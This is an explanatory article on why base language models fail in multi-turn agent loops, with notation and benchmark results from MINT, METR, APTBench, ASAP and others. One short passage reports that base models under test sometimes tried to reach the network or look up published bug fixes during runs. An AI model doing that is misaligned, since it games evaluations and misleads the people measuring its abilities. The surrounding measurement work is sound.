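# How base language models fail in multi-turn agent loops

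## What is a base model, and what does an agent loop ask of it?

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict how texts continue, and before the later training that makes it a chat assistant or an agent. An agent loop is a program that lets a language model work on a task over many steps. At each step, the model proposes a command and the program runs it and shows the model the result, repeating until the task ends. Developers mostly build such loops for assistants, which have been trained in this kind of exchange. A base model has had little or no such training, and in the loop it tends to invent the results of its own commands, write the user's lines, stop in the wrong place, repeat itself and lose the role of the agent.

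Many of these mistakes, though baffling in a conversation partner, are ordinary behaviour for a system that has learned to continue documents and is being used in an unsuitable setting. Others point to something the model cannot do. Telling the two kinds apart requires a fairly exact understanding of both the training and the loop.

### Pretraining on a stream of documents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, at every position in a corpus that now often exceeds ten trillion tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This procedure has no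 built-in end, so an outside rule has to determine when it stops.

A base model is trained on its corpus as a stream of tokens. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) describes the standard practice, in which developers join randomly chosen documents until they fill the context, the span of text that the model can read at once. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which stays close to the usual GPT set-up, adds a special end-of-text token after each document and cuts the stream at fixed offsets, regardless of where documents begin and end. The target at each position is the next token in the stream.

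The model learns to predict the end-of-text token like any other token. It learns where documents of a given kind tend to end, and that the text after the token is probably unrelated to the text before it. But the training data has no general marker for the end of one speaker's turn. Plays, interviews and forum threads contain many changes of speaker, and pretraining teaches the model to continue the text past each one.

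*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used base models to imitate people. Each prompt was a plain-text conversation with a speaker label before each message and no system message or instruction. It ended with the label of the person to be imitated, and the model continued from there. In logs of people talking to chatbots, the last label was the human user's, so the base model wrote the user's next message. If the prompt had ended with the chatbot's label, the same model would have written the chatbot's answer, because a base model works out who is speaking from the text so far.

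### What post-training adds

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or agent by training it further on examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Among other things, the model learns to follow instructions. Given a question with no other context, a base model may continue with four more questions, because exam papers list questions that way. A post-trained model is much more likely to answer.

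Post-training also teaches the model roles and where turns end. Developers format each training conversation with a chat template, a fixed layout of role labels and special tokens that turns the conversation into one text. One of these tokens, the end-of-turn token, closes a speaker's message, and chat software stops generating when the model produces it. During training, the model reads the whole conversation, but the training error usually counts only the assistant's turns, including tool calls. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from NVIDIA, describes this for supervised fine-tuning, the form of post-training that uses example conversations. Pretraining typically counts errors on all of the text, so adding records of agents at work to an ordinary pretraining corpus also trains the model to write what the tools returned.

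A chat template's layout can be separated from its special tokens, and the tokens alone can greatly affect a base model's measured performance. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes short trials of midtraining (a stage between general pretraining and post-training) on instruction data. When the data included the special tokens, the resulting base models kept emitting them in their answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, and the score on CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, fell from 32.89 to 18.91. With the same template in ordinary text, the scores were 46.02 and 29.65. The report attributes the collapse mainly to the grading program, which could no longer find the answers among the stray tokens. An agent loop also relies on a program to find usable content in the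 model's text.

### One step of the loop

The scaffold is the program that builds the model's prompt, reads its output, runs its actions and decides when to stop. It maintains the transcript, a growing record of the task, thoughts, actions and results that the model has to continue at each step. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing scaffolds to base models under the name ASAP, without a chat template or a system prompt.

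1. The scaffold assembles the transcript so far and ends it on a heading that opens a new thought.
2. The model continues the text with a thought in plain prose and then an action, such as a shell command between an opening and a closing tag.
3. The scaffold cuts off generation at the closing tag. A string that triggers such a cut is a stop sequence.
4. The parser, the part of the scaffold that extracts an action from the model's text, picks out the command.
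5. The scaffold runs the command in the real environment.
6. The scaffold appends the output to the transcript as an observation, and the next step begins with a longer text.

A run ends when the model writes a tag to submit its work, when it has used all 30 steps, or when the scaffold detects that it keeps repeating the same action. A complete run is called a trajectory.

The model performs only the second item on the list, but the other five rest on assumptions about its behavior. The cut works only if the model writes the closing tag exactly; otherwise generation continues to a length limit, which in ASAP is 2,048 tokens per step. The parser needs a command in the expected form. The model must also treat the observation as new information and choose its next action accordingly. Standard scaffolds require more. Qin and colleagues list system prompts, chat templates, prescribed tool formats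 and stable interaction over many turns, and report that base models placed directly in such scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable trajectories.

### The probability of a transcript

Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be all the tokens of a transcript, from the first word of the task to the last word of the final answer. The probability that a language model assigns to the whole is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

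Every factor has the same form: the next token, given all the earlier ones. Nothing in the product separates a token that the agent wrote from one that came out of a search tool or from the user's keyboard. A reader can of course sort the factors afterwards. Write $u$ for the user's task, $a_k$ for the thought and action of step $k$, $o_k$ for the observation that follows, and $c_k$ for everything in the transcript before step $k$. For a run of $K$ steps the same product then becomes

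$$P(u)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid c_k)\,P(o_k\mid c_k,a_k).$$

The loop uses the model to sample only actions, from $P(a_k\mid c_k)$, because the real tool supplies the observation $o_k$. But the same computation also gives the model a distribution over $o_k$ and over the user's next message. If the scaffold doesn't stop sampling at the end of the action, the model goes on to generate text that the tool or the user should supply. This is correct behavior by the standard of pretraining, since in most documents that show a command, some output follows.

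The mask of the fine-tuning stage enters through the training error, which one can write as

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In ordinary pretraining, $m_t=1$ for every token. In masked training, $m_t=0$ for tokens written by the user or the tools, so the model isn't trained to predict them. This is the first point at which it matters who wrote a token. After masked training, the model still computes a probability for every possible token at every position, so sampling from it can still produce a tool's output.

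The missing authorship also affects what the model infers from text it has already written. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical paper from DeepMind, considers a model of recorded interactions between an expert and an environment. In the records, an action is evidence about what the expert knew. An action the model draws itself carries no such evidence, yet plain next-token prediction conditions on it as if an expert had chosen it. The paper's remedy is to treat only the observations as evidence, and to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, which are choices imposed from outside that reveal nothing about the hidden state of the world. A scaffold that pastes everything into one transcript does not make this distinction. If the model guesses that a setting is in a certain file, it conditions its next step on that guess as if it had been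 written by someone who knew.

### A file search, cut and uncut

Suppose a user wants to know which file in a software project sets a server's port number. Each entry in the transcript begins with a label. The stop sequence is the label "Observation:", so the scaffold halts the model just before it would write a result. The transcript grows like this:

| Text in the transcript | Where it comes from |
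|---|---|
| Request: Which file sets the server's port? | the user |
| Thought: I can search all files for a port setting. | the model |
| Action: `grep -rn "port =" .` | the model |
| Observation: `./settings/server.ini:4:port = 8080` | the tool, through the scaffold |
| Thought: There is one match, so that is the file. | the model |
| Action: `finish settings/server.ini` | the model |

If the stop sequence is removed, the first three entries stay the same, but the model writes everything after them without stopping, and no command has run.

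| Text that the model goes on to write | Failure |
|---|---|
| Observation: `./config/app.ini:12:port = 3000` | **Invented tool output.** The project has no such file. |
| Request: Thanks! And which file sets the log level? | **Invented user line.** Nobody asked this. |
| Action: `grep -rn "port =" .` | **Repeated command.** The earlier search comes back, though it cannot answer the new question. |
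| In this tutorial we saw how to search a project with grep. Leave a comment if it helped! | **Change of voice.** The agent has turned into the writer of a blog post. |

Each entry is a reasonable guess about how a document would continue. A web page with a worked example of `grep` would show some output, might well move on to a second question, and could end with a request for comments. The path looks like one a real project would have. The damage depends on the parser. One that takes the first action and discards the rest would recover the correct search and lose nothing, while one that accepts the whole burst puts a nonexistent file into the transcript, and the model will treat that file as real at every later step. Cutting at the first "Observation:" would have prevented all four entries, but it doesn't prevent the last two in general, because a model can repeat a command or drift into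 another voice even when the scaffold cuts every step correctly.

### What "base" means in 2026

The definition at the start identifies a base model by its stage of training, after pretraining and before post-training. People could once infer a good deal about a model's training data from that stage. They can now infer less, because developers have moved material that once belonged to post-training into the later parts of pretraining.

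Developers include instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining partly because they improve test scores. In a comparison for *Olmo 3*, a mix with both scored higher on every group of base-model tests than a mix of equal size without them, with mathematics rising from 43.1 to 48.7. The developers kept the data, but because special tokens had caused trouble, they removed the chat template and separated the parts with line breaks.

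Agent trajectories have also moved into base-model training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes the clearest recent example, a model from Yandex. General pretraining took 17.5 trillion tokens, two further stages lengthened the context, and a last stage of 280 billion tokens, about 1.5 percent of the total, covered reasoning and agentic interaction. The trajectories in that stage include tool use in synthetic environments, multistep searches and software engineering, all in a chat template with system, user, assistant and tool roles, plus one specific to the model. Yandex released only the checkpoint that follows this stage, so anyone who downloads this "base" model gets one already trained on many agent transcripts. Adding them raised the model's agentic scores after later fine-tuning. Even so, the team does not regard base models as ready for agentic interaction,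 and gives each one the same fine-tuning before testing it as an agent.

Tencent also included trajectories in the pretraining corpus of *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a model of about 2 billion parameters. They make up some 200 billion of the corpus's roughly 11 trillion tokens, including 70 billion for code execution and 60 billion for multistep research. Another 20 billion are mathematics, counted as trajectories because they include planning and reflection, although they contain no explicit feedback from an environment. Singhal and colleagues used more than a million trajectories with 30 million tool calls, formatted in NVIDIA's chat template and with the tool responses masked. They name Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as other coding models with a midtraining stage. A single training run can yield several kinds of base model. Qin and colleagues followed an internal model through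 five stages of pretraining, in which it was trained first on general text, with instruction data added in the second stage and trajectories from the third onward.

A model's published description often doesn't settle what training it has had. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its model card as "pre-trained only" and not meant for direct interaction. On the same card, Qwen states that it trained the tokens that open and close a chat message so that users can fine-tune the model efficiently with the official template, and it lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". One user asked Qwen on the model's page whether the checkpoint had received instruction, chat or tool-use training.

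At the other end is TrueBase, a checkpoint trained without instruction data, which Arcee AI released because such models have become rare. In *Trinity Large*, a blog post from early 2026, the company says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. It published two pretraining checkpoints of the same 400-billion-parameter model, TrueBase after 10 trillion tokens and an ordinary Base after 17 trillion. The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, recommends TrueBase for research and probing. Base also had 7 trillion more tokens and a final phase of falling learning rates, so comparing the two in an agent loop would not isolate the effect of the instruction data.

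Even TrueBase was trained partly on synthetic text. Arcee AI reports that the 17-trillion-token corpus includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, many of them rephrasings of existing documents. The two training phases after TrueBase cover only 7 trillion tokens, so unless much of the synthetic text went unused, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it. "Untuned" is therefore a matter of degree, and a failure in an agent loop means something different in a model trained on a million tool calls than in one trained only on those that happened to appear in web text.

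## Can a base model work as an agent at all?

Some base models can work as agents, but how well they do depends heavily on the prompt. In October 2026, two research teams published end-to-end runs of base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects. The agent has to find and fix each bug, and tests check the fix. One team measured success rates from 4 to 39 percent. The other tested six base models, five of which fixed no bugs.

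Earlier studies had disagreed as well. They set the models very different tasks and gave them very different amounts of help.

### Five turns with a Python interpreter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their post-trained versions on MINT, a benchmark in which a model has up to five turns to solve a problem. In each turn, the model can write a thought, then must either run Python code or propose a solution, marking its choice with a pair of tags. The scaffold returns the interpreter's output and a reminder of how many steps and attempts remain. The model has two attempts at a solution, and if the first is wrong, the scaffold reports only that it is wrong.

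The 586 tasks come from eight older datasets and include mathematics and knowledge questions, short programming problems, and household chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulator. Wang and colleagues dropped problems that GPT-3.5 had finished within two turns, so most of the remaining tasks needed multiple turns. Base and tuned models received the same instructions and worked examples. The examples probably helped the base models most, because pretraining teaches models to continue patterns.

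The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the limit was one turn and when it was five.

| Model | Base, 1 turn | Tuned, 1 turn | Base, 5 turns | Tuned, 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.2 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 1.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 14.5 |
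| CodeLLaMA 34B | 0.2 | 2.6 | 28.2 | 17.1 |
| Lemur 70B | 1.0 | 3.8 | 26.3 | 37.0 |

The base model was ahead in five of the seven pairs with a five-turn limit. It was never ahead with a one-turn limit, but hardly any model solved anything under that limit.

Much of the base models' lead came from problems with the tuned versions. On programming problems, the tuned CodeLLaMA 34B always wrapped its code in another marker instead of the tag the prompt asked for. It solved 2.2 percent of these problems, while the base model solved 18.4 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that its developers had used that marker in the fine-tuning data and that the model had overfitted to it. In this case, post-training had taught the tuned model a format that conflicted with the scaffold, while the base model copied the examples in the prompt.

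The base LLaMA-2 70B model's overall lead of 8.5 points over the tuned model comes almost entirely from the household tasks, which make up 134 of the 586 tasks. The base model solved 59.0 percent of them, compared with 21.6 percent for the tuned model. On reasoning questions, the tuned model was slightly ahead, by 20.2 percent to 18.7. Tuning helped Lemur a great deal, which Wang and colleagues think may be because its developers had fine-tuned it on multi-turn conversations. They do not conclude that post-training harms multi-turn work in general.

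MINT does show that some base models from 2023 could use outside feedback. In a second experiment, GPT-4 played a helpful user and commented on the model's work. With these comments, the base CodeLLaMA 34B's overall success rate rose from 28.2 to 42.7 percent. On household tasks it reached 84.3 percent, matching GPT-4's score without feedback. The model is unlikely to have gained this much by ignoring the comments and merely continuing its own text. However, the smallest CodeLLaMA sometimes failed to produce output that the parser could read, and its base version solved none of the reasoning or programming tasks.

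### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI agents can do, got a much worse result from a base model in March 2024. It ran GPT-4-base, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4, in a simple scaffold that reads actions from plain text and offers Bash and Python. The 195 tasks were more varied than MINT's and often longer. An agent might have to repair a broken server, build a small web service, or clone a game by interacting with a web service that runs it. It could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

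GPT-4-base solved 5 percent (±2 points) of the tasks. In the same scaffold, the tuned version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 percent (±6 points). METR then put considerable effort into improving the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and file editing, and had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a reward model trained on human ratings picked one. These changes raised the tuned model's score to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The gain from base to tuned was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

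METR was interested in elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities needs to know how much a little more training or prompting could bring out. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction-following and basic agency before testing it.

The 5 percent figure probably underestimates what GPT-4-base could do. METR added a demonstration of agent behavior to the model's prompt, but it spent only a day or two improving that prompt and thought better results were likely. Its choice of tasks may also have widened the gap, because for some kinds of task it kept only those on which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, had some success. Small changes to the scaffold mattered even for the tuned model, which did noticeably worse with two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version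 of ReAct, than with METR's simple one.

The MINT and METR results are therefore hard to compare. The tuned models in MINT were early open ones, some of which tended to make formatting errors, and the runs ended after five turns. METR compared a base model with a polished commercial product on open-ended work. A base model can do better than tuned models in MINT and much worse in METR's comparison without the results contradicting each other.

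### Questions in place of runs

By 2025, developers were adding agent data to pretraining and wanted to know whether it helped before they paid for post-training. The usual tests of base models were little help. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) point to six models whose base versions all scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but whose scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 30 points after post-training. They considered running base models directly on agent tasks "not feasible", because base models struggle with complex instructions and many-turn tasks.

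The benchmark's questions are made from recorded trajectories. In a typical question, the model sees the task and the first several steps of a successful run, then has to give the next step. In some questions it chooses a plan from a list, and in others it writes the next shell command, which has to match the recorded one exactly. Most questions come after three solved examples. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on research with web sources.

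Across 14 base models, average scores on the software questions ranged from 22.7 for a small Llama model to 52.6 for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. No model matched the recorded next command in a bug fix more than 30.3 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because only exact matches count, so a model that writes `grep -nr` is marked wrong if the record has `grep -rn`, which does the same thing. GLM-4.5 scored zero on these commands but matched 43.2 percent of the commands for setting up a software project, the best result of any model. Its zero therefore seems more likely to come from a formatting or context-length problem than from an inability to write shell commands.

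APTBench predicts fairly well how a model will perform after post-training, but its scores are hard to interpret. In the NVIDIA study *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) used automated review to audit 1,682 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and judged 43.2 percent invalid, mostly because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. One question listed the same sentence as two options and accepted only the first. Yet when they ran the benchmark on ten base models, the ranking by average score closely matched the ranking of the tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the software half and 0.90 for the research half, where 1 would mean identical order. Faulty questions seem to add noise that largely averages out across a long test.

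Even a flawless test of single steps would not settle whether a base model can work as an agent. For each step, the model reads a history written by a competent agent or person and supplies only what comes next. It never has to continue from its own bad search or half-finished edit, which is most of what makes an agent's work difficult.

### One tool call

An agent must first produce at least one valid action, and *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small base models do so. The paper mainly tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training by themselves. As a baseline, it scored four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on seven benchmarks before any post-training.

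In the standard set-up, the base models received a chat template and, except on the GSM8K mathematics test, no examples. They averaged 7.5 percent overall and 8.5 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing yields 25 percent. With examples and no chat template, their overall average rose to 18.1 percent and their GPQA score to 22.6 percent. Their GSM8K score rose from 20.4 to 45.0 percent. The standard GSM8K prompt already contained ten worked examples, so dropping the template probably accounts for much of that rise. The official tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1 percent.

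The examples barely helped on BFCL, one of the seven benchmarks, which tests function calling. The model receives a request and a description of a function, and must write one valid call with exactly the right arguments.

| Base model, with examples | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BFCL (function calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 74.4 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 46.7 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
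| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 52.9 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-PT | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.7 |

Qwen3-4B-Base could write two thirds of the requested Python functions but produced no acceptable function calls. The only model that had any success with calls was the worst of the four at programming. Function calling therefore doesn't depend mainly on programming skill.

A short period of training can greatly improve a base model's function calling. Rank and colleagues gave each AI agent ten hours on a single GPU to train a base model for one benchmark. The best agent overall, based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average function-calling score from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. Another agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent, above the 67 percent of Google's own tuned version. The base models may already have been close to this ability and needed only to learn the format, although training on examples can also teach something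 new. Either way, an untrained base model may fail at the first step in a scaffold that requires this kind of call.

### ASAP: running the loop as plain text

A year after *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that paper, ran base models end to end after all. They built their framework, ASAP, on the idea that evaluators should treat a base model as a system for continuing text rather than as an unfinished chat model. They changed the part of existing scaffolds that interacts with the model and left the tasks and environments largely as they were.

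The model works through the plain completion loop described earlier. The transcript looks like a technical log, with Markdown headings for the thoughts and XML tags around the commands and their results. In this layout, the file search from the previous section would read as follows:

```
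## Thinking
I can search all files for a port setting.

<bash>
grep -rn "port =" .
</bash>

<observation>
./settings/server.ini:4:port = 8080
</observation>
```

ASAP also includes a reference prefix in each prompt, which is the first three steps of a tuned model's run on the same task. The tuned model is picked at random from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. These steps typically list the project's files or open a few that look relevant. Every base model under test receives the same prefix for a given task and continues from the fourth step.

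The scaffold also guards against two simple failures. If the model tries to submit its work before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the first attempt and adds a hint that at least one file needs an edit. If the model keeps issuing the same action, the scaffold blocks the repeat and adds a hint to try something else. The run ends if the model makes the same kind of mistake again. The scaffold never writes a command or an edit for the model.

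Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on every task in SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus. They ran SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions that need repeated searches.

Their main measure is Pass@$k$, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a task. If a model solved a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

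$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the reported score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ runs that contain no success. Pass@1 is simply the proportion of runs that succeeded, and with eight runs, Pass@8 is the proportion of tasks that the model solved at least once.

| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
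|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

*Pass@1 in percent, for base models without any further training.*

The best two base models fixed more than a third of the bugs end to end on a single attempt. Their tuned versions scored well above that in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, at 49 percent (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and 74 percent (MiMo-V2.5).

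Size explains little of the variation. Qwen3.5-9B did better on SWE-bench Verified than GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, and far better than the older Qwen3-30B-A3B. Differences in training data are a likelier explanation. Qwen leaves it unclear how much agent training Qwen3.5-9B-Base has had, so the success of the Qwen3.5 models doesn't show that a model trained only on ordinary documents could do the same.

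The choice of scaffold also affected scores. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored more than 3 points lower. The models' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between the two scaffolds.

Repeated runs give a better idea of how reliable the models are. Under SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2 percent of the tasks at least once in eight runs, but it solved none in all eight. If it had the same 7.4 percent chance of solving each task on every run, it would have solved about 46 percent at least once. Its successes are therefore concentrated on a minority of tasks. The stronger models were more consistent. MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 tasks in all eight runs, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 67.

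The models could have cheated by looking up the published fix for a bug. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 trajectories and found attempts to reach the network in 0.6 percent of them and apparent attempts to find a solution in 0.07 percent, so lookup during the run was not an important factor. But the models may have read some of the fixes in pretraining, since the bugs come from public projects.

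Four of the base models also received the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and were tested again in SWE-agent. The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about 3 points over their ASAP scores, reaching 24.6 and 37.5 percent, so for them a suitable text layout and a short prefix had worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. The weaker models gained much more, with Qwen3-30B-A3B rising from 7.4 to 19.6 percent and Gemma4-26B-A4B from 7.1 to 18.7. The scores alone don't show whether ASAP had failed to bring out abilities these weaker models already had or the fine-tuning taught them new ones.

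### How much the layout matters

To find out what each part of ASAP contributes, Qin and colleagues ran two of the base models three times on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. First they changed only the layout of the transcript.

| Layout | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Markdown | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| XML | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0 | 42.0 |

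The success rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B varied more than sevenfold depending on the format, even with the same tasks and tools. An evaluator who had tried only JSON might have concluded that this base model was nearly useless as an agent.

JSON is a strict notation for structured data, and many tuned models use it for tool calls. Qin and colleagues think that base models have difficulty keeping an entire interaction inside such a rigid structure. The file search above shows one way this could happen. Its command contains quotation marks, and inside a JSON string each of them needs a backslash:

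```
{"command": "grep -rn \"port =\" ."}
```

One missing backslash makes a JSON entry unreadable, and a long edit to a source file may need hundreds of them, along with an escape code for every line break. Between XML tags, the model can write the command as it would appear in any tutorial, and only the tags have to be right. Its thoughts can be ordinary prose under a heading. This fits the function-calling results of Rank and colleagues, in which base models that could write Python could not write a valid call.

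### Does the prefix do the work?

If a tuned model has taken the first three steps as a reference prefix, the result may depend as much on that model as on the base model under test. The prefix could help by showing the format, but it could also point to the file with the bug or remove the need to decide how to begin.

Qin and colleagues tested this by shortening the prefix, again on 100 tasks with three runs each.

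| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Without any prefix, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 24 percent of tasks on a single attempt and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28 percent. The best answer to the objection is therefore that these two models can start and finish tasks without steps from a tuned model. But the prefix accounts for about a quarter of the Qwen model's score and a third of MiMo's, and it may matter more for the four weaker models, which were not part of this test.

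The team also replaced the prefixes with a new set written by a single model, GLM-5.3-Flash. No score changed by more than 3 points, and MiMo-V2.5 stayed ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the results are unlikely to depend on one lucky set of prefixes. The test is weaker evidence against the main objection, because a tuned model wrote the new prefixes too.

It is still unclear how much the prefix helps by showing the format and how much by giving information about the task. The tests varied the prefix's length and author, but always used steps from the task at hand. Qin and colleagues checked that the three-step prefixes did not contain the solution, and stopped at three because some longer ones included parts of the correct edit. Even a three-step prefix gives some milder help with the task, because it shows which files an experienced agent would open first. A prefix from a different task would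 show the format without revealing anything about the bug, so comparing it with the ordinary prefix would separate the two kinds of help.

### Five models at zero

The NVIDIA study gives the strongest evidence against the claim that base models can generally work as agents. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified with only the task statement and no steps from another agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron all scored 0.0 percent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 20.2 percent.

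The Qwen model is the only one that both teams tested, and their results for it roughly agree. ASAP's result without a prefix was 24.0 percent on a sample of 100 tasks. The two studies therefore seem to contradict each other largely because they tested different models. Yu and colleagues think the Qwen model is an exception because of its familiarity with agent-style text more than its coding ability. Their comparison with the tuned versions supports this. The Qwen model did best in the loop as a base model, but after post-training it reaches 69.2 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches 80.6 percent.

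Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment that gave the base models much more help. They took successful runs by strong tuned models and ran the tests after edits to find the decisive step, the first at which the tests passed. Then they replayed each run up to just before that step and let a base model take over for at most three steps. The next table compares the results with those of the runs that started from the task statement. A task in the replay experiment counts as solved if any of 16 attempts passed the tests.

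| Base model | From the task statement, one attempt | From just before the decisive step, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 57.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0 | 26.5 |

The two columns can't be subtracted from each other, because the second covers only 98 selected tasks and allows many more attempts, but the change in ranking is still informative. Three models that solved nothing when they started from the task statement overtook the Qwen model once they had a working history to continue. Evidently they could write a correct fix, even though the runs from the task statement didn't show it.

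This is still far from working as an agent, because another agent had already explored the project, found the fault and often made edits before the base model took over. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer, original programming tasks, the same procedure produced much lower scores, from 2.5 percent for Nemotron-3-Nano to 41.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Even with a full history, the base models needed a program between them and the scaffold. The program turned each request into a plain transcript with role labels, added a line asking for exactly one edit, and wrote the opening characters of the action so that the model's first token would fall inside a command. In a small trial on eight DeepSWE histories, supplying those opening characters raised the share of outputs with a readable action from 27 to 50 percent. Asking for a short plan before the action lowered the share from 56 to 38 percent.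 In ASAP, the stronger models cope with a thought before every action, which suggests that the effect of a plan depends on the layout around it.

Neither team ran the five zero-scoring models with ASAP's tags and three-step prefix. That experiment would show whether a better opening is all these models need or whether they would still fail partway through the task.

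## Why does it write the tool's output itself?

A base model writes the tool's output because most documents that show a command also show its result. A tutorial on `grep` includes the matching lines, and a forum post gives the error message under the command that caused it.

Whether the invented output is correct depends on whether the model has the information needed to predict it. The result of `echo $((17*23))` follows from the command, so a model that can multiply will predict 391. The result of searching a project for its port setting depends on files that the model hasn't read. In the notation used earlier, a sampled output matches the true output $o^*$ with probability $P(o^*\mid c_k,a_k)$. For the port search, this probability is small even for an ideal predictor, because thousands of paths and port numbers fit the transcript about equally well. A better base model won't necessarily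 invent less in this situation, and its inventions will look more realistic.

### Running code without an interpreter

Some base models predict program output as part of ordinary problem solving. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several models problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, with no means of running code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, wrote Python in 65.0 percent of its answers. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then the word "output" and the number 10.816653826391969. The predicted number matches the true value, √117, to 14 decimal places. The model then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13.

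| Model | Kind | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | fine-tuned | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

*All figures are percentages. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, the paper gives 28.0 in one place and 35.0 in another; only 28.0 fits the model's overall score of 49.4.*

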